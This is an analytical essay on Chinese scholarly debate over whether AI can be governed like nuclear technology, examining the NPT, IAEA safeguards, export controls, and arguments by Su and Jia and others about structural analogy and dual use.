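# Chinese scholars on whether AI can be governed like nuclear technology

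## Nuclear controls, the IAEA proposal for AI, and the Chinese debate

The nuclear analogy in AI governance is the claim that artificial intelligence is similar enough to nuclear technology for nuclear controls to guide its governance. The best-known proposal based on this analogy, in circulation since 2023, is for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Chinese scholars of international security and technology policy disagree about the analogy. Their views have some practical importance because China is one of the two leading countries in AI, and an agency without it would not cover a large part of the industry.

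"Nuclear control" refers to several instruments that governments created at different times, for different purposes and with different members. The IAEA says non-proliferation relies on several mechanisms, including political commitments, multilateral treaties and other binding agreements. People who argue for or against copying nuclear control for AI often have only one of these instruments in mind, and not always the same one.

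### The treaty, the agency, the export rules and the arms agreements

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff.

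Under Articles I and II, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them, and all other parties promise not to make or accept them. Countries that renounce nuclear weapons get two things in return. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help them develop it to do so, with particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

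That last promise is the contentious one. In Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), a representative of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accused a handful of nuclear-armed states of frustrating disarmament and undermining the treaty. The NPT has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), and in May 2026 they failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the treaty. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

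The IAEA is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and its founding document, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), took effect on 29 July 1957. The agency has two tasks, promotion and safeguards. For promotion, the Statute authorises it to assist research, supply materials and equipment, train and exchange scientists, and write safety standards, with attention to the needs of poorer regions. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material and facilities. Promotion was part of the agency's purpose from the start. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency at the University of Vienna, argues that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology, limit the spread of weapons, legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, and shape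 the new order while it was forming.

The Statute alone gives the agency fairly narrow inspection rights. It can apply safeguards to materials and projects it handles itself, and otherwise where states request them. Inspection became general only with Article III of the NPT, which obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement covering all the source material (chiefly uranium and thorium) and all the plutonium and enriched uranium in its peaceful activities. The agency's power to inspect and the states' duty to admit inspectors therefore come from two documents more than ten years apart. An IAEA-style agency for AI without a treaty like the NPT behind it would have to wait for states to invite its inspectors.

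With both documents in place, the safeguards system is large. According to a summary of the agency's report for 2025 in the Egyptian outlet El Balad, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements, and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) also reports nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals, all used to track a physical substance.

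Article III leaves out the five nuclear-weapon states. They accept safeguards only through voluntary offer agreements, which cover civilian material and sites, according to the Arms Control Association. El Balad reports that the agency's conclusion about the five for 2025 extends only to material in selected facilities. The agreements also allow these states to withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified items and facilities, according to the IAEA. The United States and China, the two countries an AI agency would most need to reach, are both exempt nuclear-weapon states. Compulsory inspection of their AI developers would impose a duty that neither has ever had under the NPT.

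The IAEA has limited power to enforce its rules. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are limited to cutting off assistance, asking for the return of supplied material and suspending the rights of membership. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states holds a veto. The agency also depends on access, as Iran shows. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran since June 2025. AP notes that Iran has kept inspectors away from the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency could usefully tell the world what it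 was unable to verify, but it could not make Iran let inspectors in.

Export controls apply to suppliers. The NPT forbids its parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Governments apply this rule through their own licensing laws, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting states, agrees on common guidelines for them. Some suppliers sell only to states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement. Hiroshima Prefecture's (2026) survey of how states meet their nuclear commitments puts these controls under a separate heading from IAEA safeguards. The two are rightly separated, because an exporter can refuse a sale without any inspection in the buyer's country.

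The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, limited weapons that the two governments already had, and the two governments checked each other's compliance without the IAEA. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which set strict limits on missile defences, and the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations to replace it. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *The Aftermath* that there is no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The NPT and its inspections continue, which is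 perhaps the clearest evidence that they are separate from the arms treaties.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), conflate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. They contrast AI with a nuclear order that they say rests mainly on treaties led by those two countries, such as the NPT. They are right about who led it, since the treaty names both governments and Britain as its depositaries. But the NPT binds 191 parties and chiefly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the missile treaties bound two countries that had thousands of them.

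Each type of nuclear control raises different questions about AI. If the model is the missile treaties, the question is whether Washington and Beijing would accept limits on their own systems. If it is the NPT and the IAEA, the questions are whether most countries would submit to inspection while a few leading countries kept what they had, and whether inspectors would have anything to count. If it is export controls, the narrower question is whether a small number of suppliers can withhold something that AI developers cannot do without. Evidence against one of these models is not necessarily evidence against the others.

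### How the proposal for AI arose

The proposal came first from industry. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This body would govern highly capable systems in case they led to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Altman also cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent when he testified before the US Senate in May, as Röhrlich recounts. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first high-level open meeting on AI and security, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international AI regulator similar to the IAEA.

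On 13 October of that year Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. Su and Jia treat this article as the most representative statement of the analogy and write that Guterres then drew on it, but he had spoken three months earlier. The error matters a little because it makes a technology company's proposal appear to come from Cold War strategy. Within about six months, the analogy had been used to support two different instruments. OpenAI's founders had proposed an agency like the IAEA, while Kissinger and Allison, as their title indicates and as Su and Jia summarise them, looked to the nuclear past for ways to stop an arms race.

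Later proposals took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. In December 2023, a UN advisory panel of thirty-nine experts issued a report that assumed there would be several institutions but did not settle how closely they should connect. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult for one global body. The IAEA nonetheless remained the usual example, and Chinese scholars were still debating it as a model in 2025.

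That argument mixes three questions. The first is whether AI resembles nuclear technology in how it spreads, who makes it and what harm it can do. The second is whether an agency for AI should copy the IAEA, which is a question of institutional design that resemblance alone does not settle. The third is whether AI belongs in nuclear command systems, which states use to detect an attack and to authorise and transmit a launch order. This third question comes up in the same journals, often from the same people, and Su and Jia cite the widespread worry that AI could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation as one reason scholars link the two technologies so readily. But it is separate from the dispute over the nuclear analogy, which concerns only the first two. A government could keep AI out of every launch decision and still think an IAEA for AI absurd, or it could support such an agency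 and still allow AI into launch decisions.

### Who is speaking in the Chinese debate

The Chinese participants work at public universities and at think tanks that answer to official bodies. None of these institutions is independent of the state in the way that a privately funded institute in Washington or London might be, but some are considerably closer to the government than others.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large research organisation in Beijing, is the closest to government. Foreign analysts generally describe it as attached to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies come under the Shanghai municipal government, and advising on foreign policy is a main part of their work. Analysts at such institutes write for officials as well as for the public, and outsiders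 see only what is written for the public.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has two relevant centres, the Institute for AI International Governance and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes both centres as well connected to policymakers and says both have voiced concern about extreme risks from AI. The institute does policy research. Xue Lan heads it, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary chair. It also runs a yearly international forum on AI governance, which met in Melbourne in 2025, and Tsinghua University reports the launch of a joint hub with the United Nations University. CISS shares many of the institute's staff but covers security more broadly. It organises a "track II" dialogue on AI with the Brookings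 Institution in Washington, in which scholars and former officials talk without speaking for their governments, though governments commonly hear what was said. These connections give the centres ways to influence officials, but they don't show that officials adopt the centres' views.

Peking University's School of International Studies, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are further from government. Their scholars teach, publish in academic journals and compete for grants, and some also advise ministries. The School of International Studies' website carries the bimonthly journal 国际政治研究 (international political studies), which published Su and Jia's article. Both are associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of International and Public Affairs. Their article does not represent the Peking school's opinion, since a journal does not necessarily endorse what it publishes.

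The notes to that article are a fair guide to how much official backing such a publication has. The authors thank the journal's anonymous reviewers, acknowledge a youth grant from the state-run National Social Science Fund, and accept sole responsibility for the contents. The grant suggests that a state funding body thought the subject worth supporting, but not that anybody in government approved the conclusions.

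An article of this kind is good evidence of what its authors argue and on what grounds. It also shows that Chinese editors will print the argument, which is informative because the authorities supervise publishing. It is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in negotiations, and it does not show how many colleagues agree. A missing view is even harder to interpret, because perhaps nobody holds it, or perhaps those who do have chosen not to write it down. An author's closeness to government makes it more likely that officials have read the article, but it may also make the author more careful. A blunt article from a university can therefore be a better guide to its author's real opinion than a carefully worded one from a ministry's think tank.

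### Three possible verdicts

Scholars' answers to the proposal fall into three broad classes. The first is that an IAEA-style agency, with suitable changes, could do for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A scholar who holds this view must also believe that something in AI is, like uranium and plutonium, scarce and visible enough for inspectors to track, and that the countries that matter would let the inspectors in.

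A scholar may also conclude that the IAEA model is partly useful, and might keep its safety standards, scientific exchanges or help for developing countries but drop compulsory inspection. Because almost anyone can find something to admire in a seventy-year-old organisation, this position is vague unless the scholar names the function that should carry over and explains why that one would also work for AI.

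The harshest criticism of the proposal is that it is misconceived, meaning that nuclear-style control would be the wrong remedy even if every government signed, because it would aim at the wrong target or cause harm of its own. This is a stronger claim than calling the proposal unattainable, as someone might who thinks inspection would be the right remedy but expects the United States and China to refuse it.

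All three are judgments about the agency, and a person's view of how closely AI resembles nuclear technology does not determine them. Someone who believes AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology may see no hope of inspecting software. It is also possible to think the two technologies are very different and still want international inspectors for AI, because airlines and banks have inspectors too.

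## What makes a historical comparison sound

Su and Jia's article is one of the fullest Chinese treatments of the nuclear analogy. They reject the analogy as people commonly use it, but they first present the case for it fairly.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison see three similarities. Both technologies have military and civilian uses and could change the balance of power between states. Both could do catastrophic and irreversible harm, and supporters treat the nuclear arms race as a warning about AI. Both therefore need governing urgently. Su and Jia point out that each claim depends on the one before it. People expect great harm because they expect great change, and they want controls quickly because they expect great harm. Both technologies also arrived when relations between two great powers were turning hostile, so they mattered more to governments than they might have in calmer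 times.

Su and Jia attribute some of the analogy's popularity to habit. Strategists had already compared cyber weapons and drones with nuclear weapons, and several prominent writers on AI and war, including Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, had worked on nuclear questions for years. Psychological research makes this explanation plausible. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the relevant film when it resembled the case on the surface, but only 30 percent did when the surface resemblance was weak. However, experts are better at spotting underlying patterns, and long study of nuclear weapons can also make people sceptical of comparisons with them. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz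 and Kahn (2025) object that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

### Structure and surface

Su and Jia judge the analogy using structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of how analogies work. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which introduced the theory, distinguishes attributes, which describe a single thing, from relations, which connect two or more. A good analogy carries over relations and drops attributes. Someone told that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow. Relations that belong to a connected system, such as a causal explanation, count for more than isolated ones. Listeners therefore carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, which is part of the reason the planets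 orbit it, but ignore the fact that it is hotter than they are, which doesn't help explain the orbits.

On this theory the number of shared features matters little. A battery differs from a reservoir in size, shape, colour and substance, yet the comparison is good because both store energy and release it to provide power. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features that only AI has, and judge the differences weightier. Listing features can't establish that, because a difference matters only if it breaks the causal chain on which a particular nuclear control depends. For safeguards, the chain is roughly that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that these are hard to make, and that an inspector who can account for them can therefore tell whether a state is diverting them to weapons. A sound comparison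 with AI would need a counterpart for each step.

Su and Jia object that the usual comparison carries over no such chain. They think AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in that each stands out from the other technologies of its time, which they call a likeness of difference. The tallest building in a city and the tallest person in it are alike in the same way, but that likeness would not help a doctor learn from an architect.

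Gentner's theory supports them on this point. She notes that "large" implicitly means large for its class, so a large star and a large mouse differ greatly in size, and she counts such words as attributes. "Disruptive" seems to work the same way, because it means more disruptive than most technologies of the period. Gentner calls a comparison between two things that share only attributes a mere appearance match, which explains very little.

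Su and Jia describe a "disruptive-technology fallacy" (颠覆性技术误区), in which people exaggerate how far AI differs from other modern technologies and then look for common lessons in two outliers from different periods. They suspect that this kind of analogy is the most misleading of all. Nuclear weapons are also an odd model. Su and Jia cite Horowitz, who describes them as a rare case of a technology that changed international politics almost regardless of how states used it.

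This is a good answer to arguments from scale alone, such as that AI will be as important as the atomic bomb and so needs an agency like the IAEA. It is a weaker answer to the claim that harm grows as more people acquire a dangerous capability, because that claim is about causes and might be true of both technologies, however exceptional they are.

Su and Jia make a better argument elsewhere in the article, and this one does concern structure. With nuclear technology, they say, the regulator knows what the danger is but not where it lies, which they call information asymmetry. With AI, nobody can say in advance what the dangers are or where they will arise, which they call shared ignorance (共同无知). So an inspector can find hidden uranium but can't search for an AI danger that nobody has thought of.

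The contrast is slightly overstated, though, because some of AI's dangers are familiar in kind. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists make new medicines and could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. A regulator worried about that knows what the danger is and lacks only information about who is doing it. Shared ignorance is a fair description of the rest of AI's risks, which may be most of them.

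### Leading sectors and diffusion

Su and Jia find leading-sector theory, a theory of international relations, behind the word "disruptive." According to this theory, countries become great powers by mastering the most productive new technologies before their rivals do. The standard examples are Britain, with steam-powered textiles, and Germany, with chemicals. Anyone who counts both nuclear technology and AI among such technologies will expect governments to race for AI as they raced for the bomb, and may want similar controls to stop them cutting corners on safety.

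Su and Jia doubt that being first with a technology decides who gains power, and that nuclear technology and AI belong in the same class. On the first point they rely on Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most when a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads quickly through its whole economy, whoever invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarize his main cases in a set of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by using basic chemical processes in many industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computing spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Su and Jia add that electrification took fifty years to raise productivity.

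Ding's theory weakens the analogy. The bomb mattered because a country that had it could deter an enemy, even if it never used nuclear technology in its factories. If AI strengthens a country mainly through widespread use, a government that guards it like a weapon will lose much of the benefit. But the theory is about economic growth and doesn't cover how to prevent accidents or misuse, so a government could accept it, want AI in every factory, and still want very few people to have the most dangerous models.

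In his review of Ding's book, Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that Ding gives no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, and that his argument about the present depends on AI being one. Drezner also says the book leaves out politics. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, want more attention to the political barriers that governments put up against diffusion. Nuclear export controls are one such barrier, so nuclear technology spread slowly partly because it was controlled. This is a problem for Su and Jia, who treat the difference in diffusion as a reason why control suited nuclear technology and won't suit AI.

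Ding himself still draws on nuclear history. He has studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety to learn when rivals might share safety technology for AI, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

### The harms Su and Jia predict

Su and Jia think the analogy does practical harm. They argue that comparing AI with the bomb strengthens the belief that AI is a revolutionary technology and gives it a political meaning it does not inherently have. That belief is fairly new. They cite Amandeep Singh Gill, who wrote in 2020 that AI weapons could not affect the global balance of power the way nuclear weapons had.

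Su and Jia expect the belief to lead to securitisation, in which governments treat a subject as a threat to national security and so justify exceptional measures. Their example is the dispute over whether OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek should release their models openly. Opponents say this could hand important technology to an adversary. Su and Jia draw on nuclear history to suggest that work that touches national security tends to move into secret programmes with few participants. If AI work did the same, it would lose the outside developers who help to improve it.

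Su and Jia also worry that AI may draw so much money and talent that a country misses the next important technology. Nobody can identify that technology in advance, and it may need decades of support. AI itself goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, long before most people thought it important. Su and Jia grant that AI's present share of resources is understandable.

These are predictions, and Su and Jia do not measure any of them. AI would probably attract investors and defence ministries even if nobody had compared it to the bomb, because it promises profits and has military uses. To blame the analogy, one would need to show that governments or the public react differently to another comparison. Su and Jia's closest evidence is research that traces public fear of AI to what experts say, since no disaster had caused it. That makes it plausible that experts' comparisons matter, but it doesn't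 show that the nuclear comparison in particular does.

There is also some evidence against the prediction about secrecy, because several of the scholars in Hatz's review have used nuclear history to argue against secrecy. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project. He infers that ideas would leak from a leading AI project too, leaving it little time for safety work before rivals caught up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the early nuclear years that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

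### Sincere and strategic uses of history

Following earlier research, Su and Jia describe two ways that historical analogies and policy preferences can be connected. Some people sincerely believe that a past event resembles the present and base their policy on it. Others already know what policy they want and pick the history that supports it. Su and Jia find both in the nuclear analogy. As an example of the second, they say American hawks promote the comparison with the Cold War to mobilise opinion at home for a harder line on China.

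The distinction helps predict who might change their mind. Better information may persuade a sincere believer, while someone who wants the policy for other reasons will look for another analogy. It doesn't show whether a comparison is sound, because a person with an ulterior motive may still pick an apt precedent. The distinction also applies beyond the hawks. For example, a government that wants access to foreign chips has an interest in comparing AI with electricity.

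Su and Jia come close to using comparisons strategically themselves. They suggest that experts could reassure the public with comparisons that do not cause panic, such as the internet, biotechnology, electricity or the steam engine. They also mention aspartame and polyethylene, which like AI go into many other products. They think these comparisons are more accurate than the nuclear one, but they chose them partly for their effect on the audience.

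### Borrowing a single instrument

Even if Su and Jia are right that AI and nuclear technology are a poor match overall, some part of nuclear governance could still be worth copying. They accept borrowing from a field that is otherwise unlike AI when they suggest that AI governance could learn from food safety, because both require many varied and complicated standards. They also say that no single past technology matches AI completely, which is a reason to borrow from several.

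One of their own recommendations is fairly close to nuclear practice. They write that controls should apply to the components that allow AI to spread, not to its final form, and they offer this as an alternative to the non-proliferation approach. But nuclear safeguards also track material long before anyone has made a bomb from it. Su and Jia reply, in effect, that controlling materials and facilities would not be enough for AI, because its governance has to cover algorithms and data too. That may be so, but it is an argument about what inspectors can track, and the disruptive-technology fallacy is irrelevant to it.

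Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, takes this piecemeal approach in her review of English-language research that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She sorted the 43 works she selected into four problem areas. The table gives one lesson from each area and the similarity it depends on.

| Problem area | A lesson from the nuclear domain | What would have to be alike |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to preserve American dominance | Rivals distrust a plan that favours the leader |
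| International security and strategy | States that can destroy each other may deter each other; some scholars think threats to AI infrastructure could deter a bid for dominance | Each side can find and damage what the other depends on |
| International institutions and agreements | Inspectors can check whether states divert material to weapons | AI depends on something that inspectors can count |
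| Domestic safety regulation | Developers of a hazardous technology should have to show that its risks stay below set limits | Somebody can estimate the risks before the system is in use |

Only the lesson about inspection depends on AI having an equivalent of uranium. The Baruch Plan offers lessons about suspicious governments whether they want to control a metal or a computer program. A safety regulator can copy a rule from nuclear power even if AI spreads faster than reactors did, although the shared ignorance Su and Jia describe would make the limits hard to set.

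Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts for describing rivalry, warnings about what failed, and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously. She agrees that copying a policy directly requires the technologies to be closely alike, and most of the works she covers that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits. The scholars Su and Jia criticise are therefore often more cautious than the article implies. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper they cite for the analogy, McNamara (2024) reports the views of the comparison's critics as well as its supporters.

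Hatz's sample favours her conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so a scholar who had studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it would probably not appear. The sample also includes nothing written in Chinese. It is good evidence that people can use the analogy in several ways, but much weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, also divides the subject by problem. His paper *超越二元论* (roughly, "Beyond dualism", 2025), published in the same journal issue as Su and Jia, sorts relations between countries over AI into four types, according to how serious the risk is and how easily people can identify it. The types are regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation, and cautious separation. Military deployment, critical infrastructure and sensitive data tend to carry high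 risk, while commercial and social services carry less. Qi adds that countries and other actors judge the same risk differently, which makes some of them less willing to cooperate than others. A scheme like his allows for strict, nuclear-style control of a few grave and recognisable dangers alongside much lighter rules for everything else, a combination that people can easily miss when they accept or reject the nuclear analogy as a whole.

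## Dual use: military and civilian applications

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear technology is the standard example, since power stations and bombs rely on the same physics. AI also has both kinds of application, and supporters of the nuclear analogy conclude that it needs a body like the IAEA to keep it out of dangerous weapons while letting hospitals and factories use it.

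Having both military and civilian uses is not enough to justify international inspection of a technology. Lorries carry both food and soldiers, and farmers and bomb-makers both use fertiliser, but no international agency inspects either. For AI to warrant such an agency, its military uses would also have to matter enough, and someone would have to be able to tell military work from civilian work.

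### How much AI changes war

Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argues in *智能武器* (roughly, "Intelligent weapons") that AI will transform warfare and make a new arms race unavoidable. He also thinks it will make nuclear war more likely, because a country losing to a better-equipped enemy may turn to tactical nuclear weapons. Huang (2019) was more cautious in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (roughly, "AI and the next ten years of international relations"), where he wrote that AI could not yet fundamentally change the global military balance. The nuclear comparison was already common by then. Cai Cuihong, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, reports that AI and unmanned vehicles have been called a "second nuclear weapon".

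Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) studied the question in more detail and reached a more measured answer in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "AI's effect on the form of war and its strategic significance"). Jia Zifang (not Su's co-author Jia Kai) was a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang was an associate professor at Peking University.

According to these scholars, AI helps a drone or an aircraft interpret images, sound and radio signals, and it makes unmanned units cheaper, mainly by saving time. A fighter pilot needs about five years of training, whereas engineers can copy a trained program into every new machine. An enemy can disable present forces by destroying enough of the few critical points they depend on, such as command centres, bases and aircraft carriers. Cheap units make it possible to use swarms of similar drones instead, which have no such centre and can go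 on fighting after heavy losses. AI also speeds up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage.

Jia and Wang call AI an "enabler" (赋能器), meaning that it improves the networked forces that armies already have. They do not rank it with gunpowder, machinery or the computer. Unlike Huang, they expect it to leave nuclear deterrence undisturbed.

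The scholars wrote that AI was good at tasks with clear rules, such as board games and image recognition, and doubted that it could do much more for strategic decisions than process data. General-purpose language models, which answer open-ended questions, have since made that limit less certain. But the rest of their account, that AI enters armed forces through existing weapons and networks, does not depend on that limit.

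Su and Jia cite Jia and Wang's article when they set out the case for the nuclear analogy, but on the cited pages Jia and Wang only report a comparison made by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. In 2017 Allen and Chan rated AI's long-run effect on national security as on a par with that of nuclear technology, aircraft and computers. Aircraft and computers spread through civilian life without anything like nuclear safeguards, so the comparison is a weak argument for an IAEA-style agency.

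In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (roughly, "The militarisation of AI and how China and the United States might respond together"), Zhu Rongsheng (2021), of Tsinghua's CISS, described two camps. One expects AI to change international security as nuclear weapons did, and the other regards it as an "amplifier" of existing weapons. Zhu, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023) came close to the second camp in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (roughly, "AI's challenges to international security and their governance"). They write that nuclear weapons showed their power as soon as they existed, but that AI has to be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can transform a battlefield.

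If AI is an enabler, its military importance supports the nuclear analogy less than one might expect. In 2016 the University of Cincinnati developed ALPHA, an air-combat program that beat experienced pilots in simulation. Jia and Wang note that it could run on a $35 computer. Although ALPHA is impressive as a weapon, it is very different from a nuclear bomb programme, which needs material that has hardly any other use.

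### Where the two kinds of work divide

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers usually want about 90 percent. Ordinary power stations don't need uranium enriched to 90 percent, so a government that makes it needs to explain why. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which is chemically separated from used reactor fuel in a process called reprocessing.

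The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium is fit for a reactor. This is why a government can insist its enrichment plant is peaceful while its neighbours are alarmed. But instruments can measure the level of enrichment, and a given level means the same thing in every country.

Nuclear technology also has relatively few uses. Horowitz and Kahn point out that it supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and that its most important use in international politics is in weapons. It has other uses too, and Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and colleagues (2023), in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (roughly, "Building international rules for the development of AI"), mention the IAEA's interest in health, water management and fusion research. A regulator can still list most of these uses in advance.

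Nobody could write such a list for AI. Su and Jia describe it as a component of many products, services and systems, with a value that depends on where people apply it. One generative model can run a customer-service line, write code or tutor a child, and its developers may not have foreseen all three uses. Military uses arise in the same way. Jia and Wang explain that AI is suited to reading battlefield signals because the task resembles civilian image recognition. AI development has no stage comparable to enrichment at which the work becomes recognisably military.

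Su and Jia call AI an "infrastructure technology" (基础设施性技术) and not merely a "weapon technology" (武器性技术), because it also affects the economy, society and culture. They do not deny that AI has a place in weapons, but they object that the comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to this one use and away from the others.

They also present AI's role as infrastructure as a stabilising factor, which could offset some of the danger. But being infrastructure doesn't make a technology stabilising. Railways were infrastructure too, and in 1914 they carried armies to the front. An enabler in Jia and Wang's sense is infrastructure for an army much as it is for a hospital.

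The contrast is more useful for showing what countries would give up under controls. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but going without AI may deprive it of much besides weapons. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Otherwise, there is no obvious point at which a country becomes an "AI power", as it becomes a nuclear power with its first test.

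### Electricity, steam engines and food

Su and Jia prefer several other comparisons to the nuclear one. Two of these, electricity and the steam engine, illustrate AI's generality, since both found uses in almost every industry. Su and Jia credit the electricity comparison to a 2019 article by Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, in the journal 国际政治科学.

According to Jia and Wang, Fu also wrote in the same article that war might enter an intelligent age in which swarms of autonomous weapons did much of the fighting, although she thought the military effects very uncertain. Zhu and colleagues cite her view that AI could change the economic and military balance between countries and even set off a new rise and fall of great powers. Someone can therefore compare AI to electricity and still expect it to transform war, because the comparison concerns how widely AI will be used and is little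 guide to how dangerous it will be.

The steam engine, a comparison Su and Jia take from Michael Horowitz, is more helpful for thinking about how to control AI. Steam drove both cotton mills and warships. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit the number and size of their battleships but did not restrict their engines. A similar treaty for AI would limit particular weapons without restricting the development of the software in them.

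The comparisons with the internet and biotechnology are meant to show that AI is dispersed and varied, with no single centre of control. Biotechnology is an odd choice for reassuring the public, because it can also be used to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate, forbids its parties to hold biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same microbe may therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme.

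Su and Jia see biotechnology as a reason to worry less about AI, but Zhu and colleagues report that Allen compared AI with biological weapons to argue that the United States should restrain itself. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, when its nuclear arsenal already deterred attack, and Allen thought it could likewise do without AI that might endanger its own territory.

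Food safety is the only one of these comparisons that directly concerns regulation. Regulators set separate limits for milk, shellfish and other foods, and AI may likewise need separate rules for uses such as medicine and banking. However, food law deals mostly with careless producers. It is less useful against someone who buys a safe product and uses it to hurt people, which is one of the main worries about AI.

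### A chemistry student and a poisoner

Suppose a general model explains chemical reactions to students and could also help a poisoner. An agency could not protect the public by separating civilian models from military ones, because both people use the same model and the poisoner is a civilian. They would also ask many of the same questions. A student, for example, needs to know which chemicals give off toxic gas when mixed in order to avoid mixing them.

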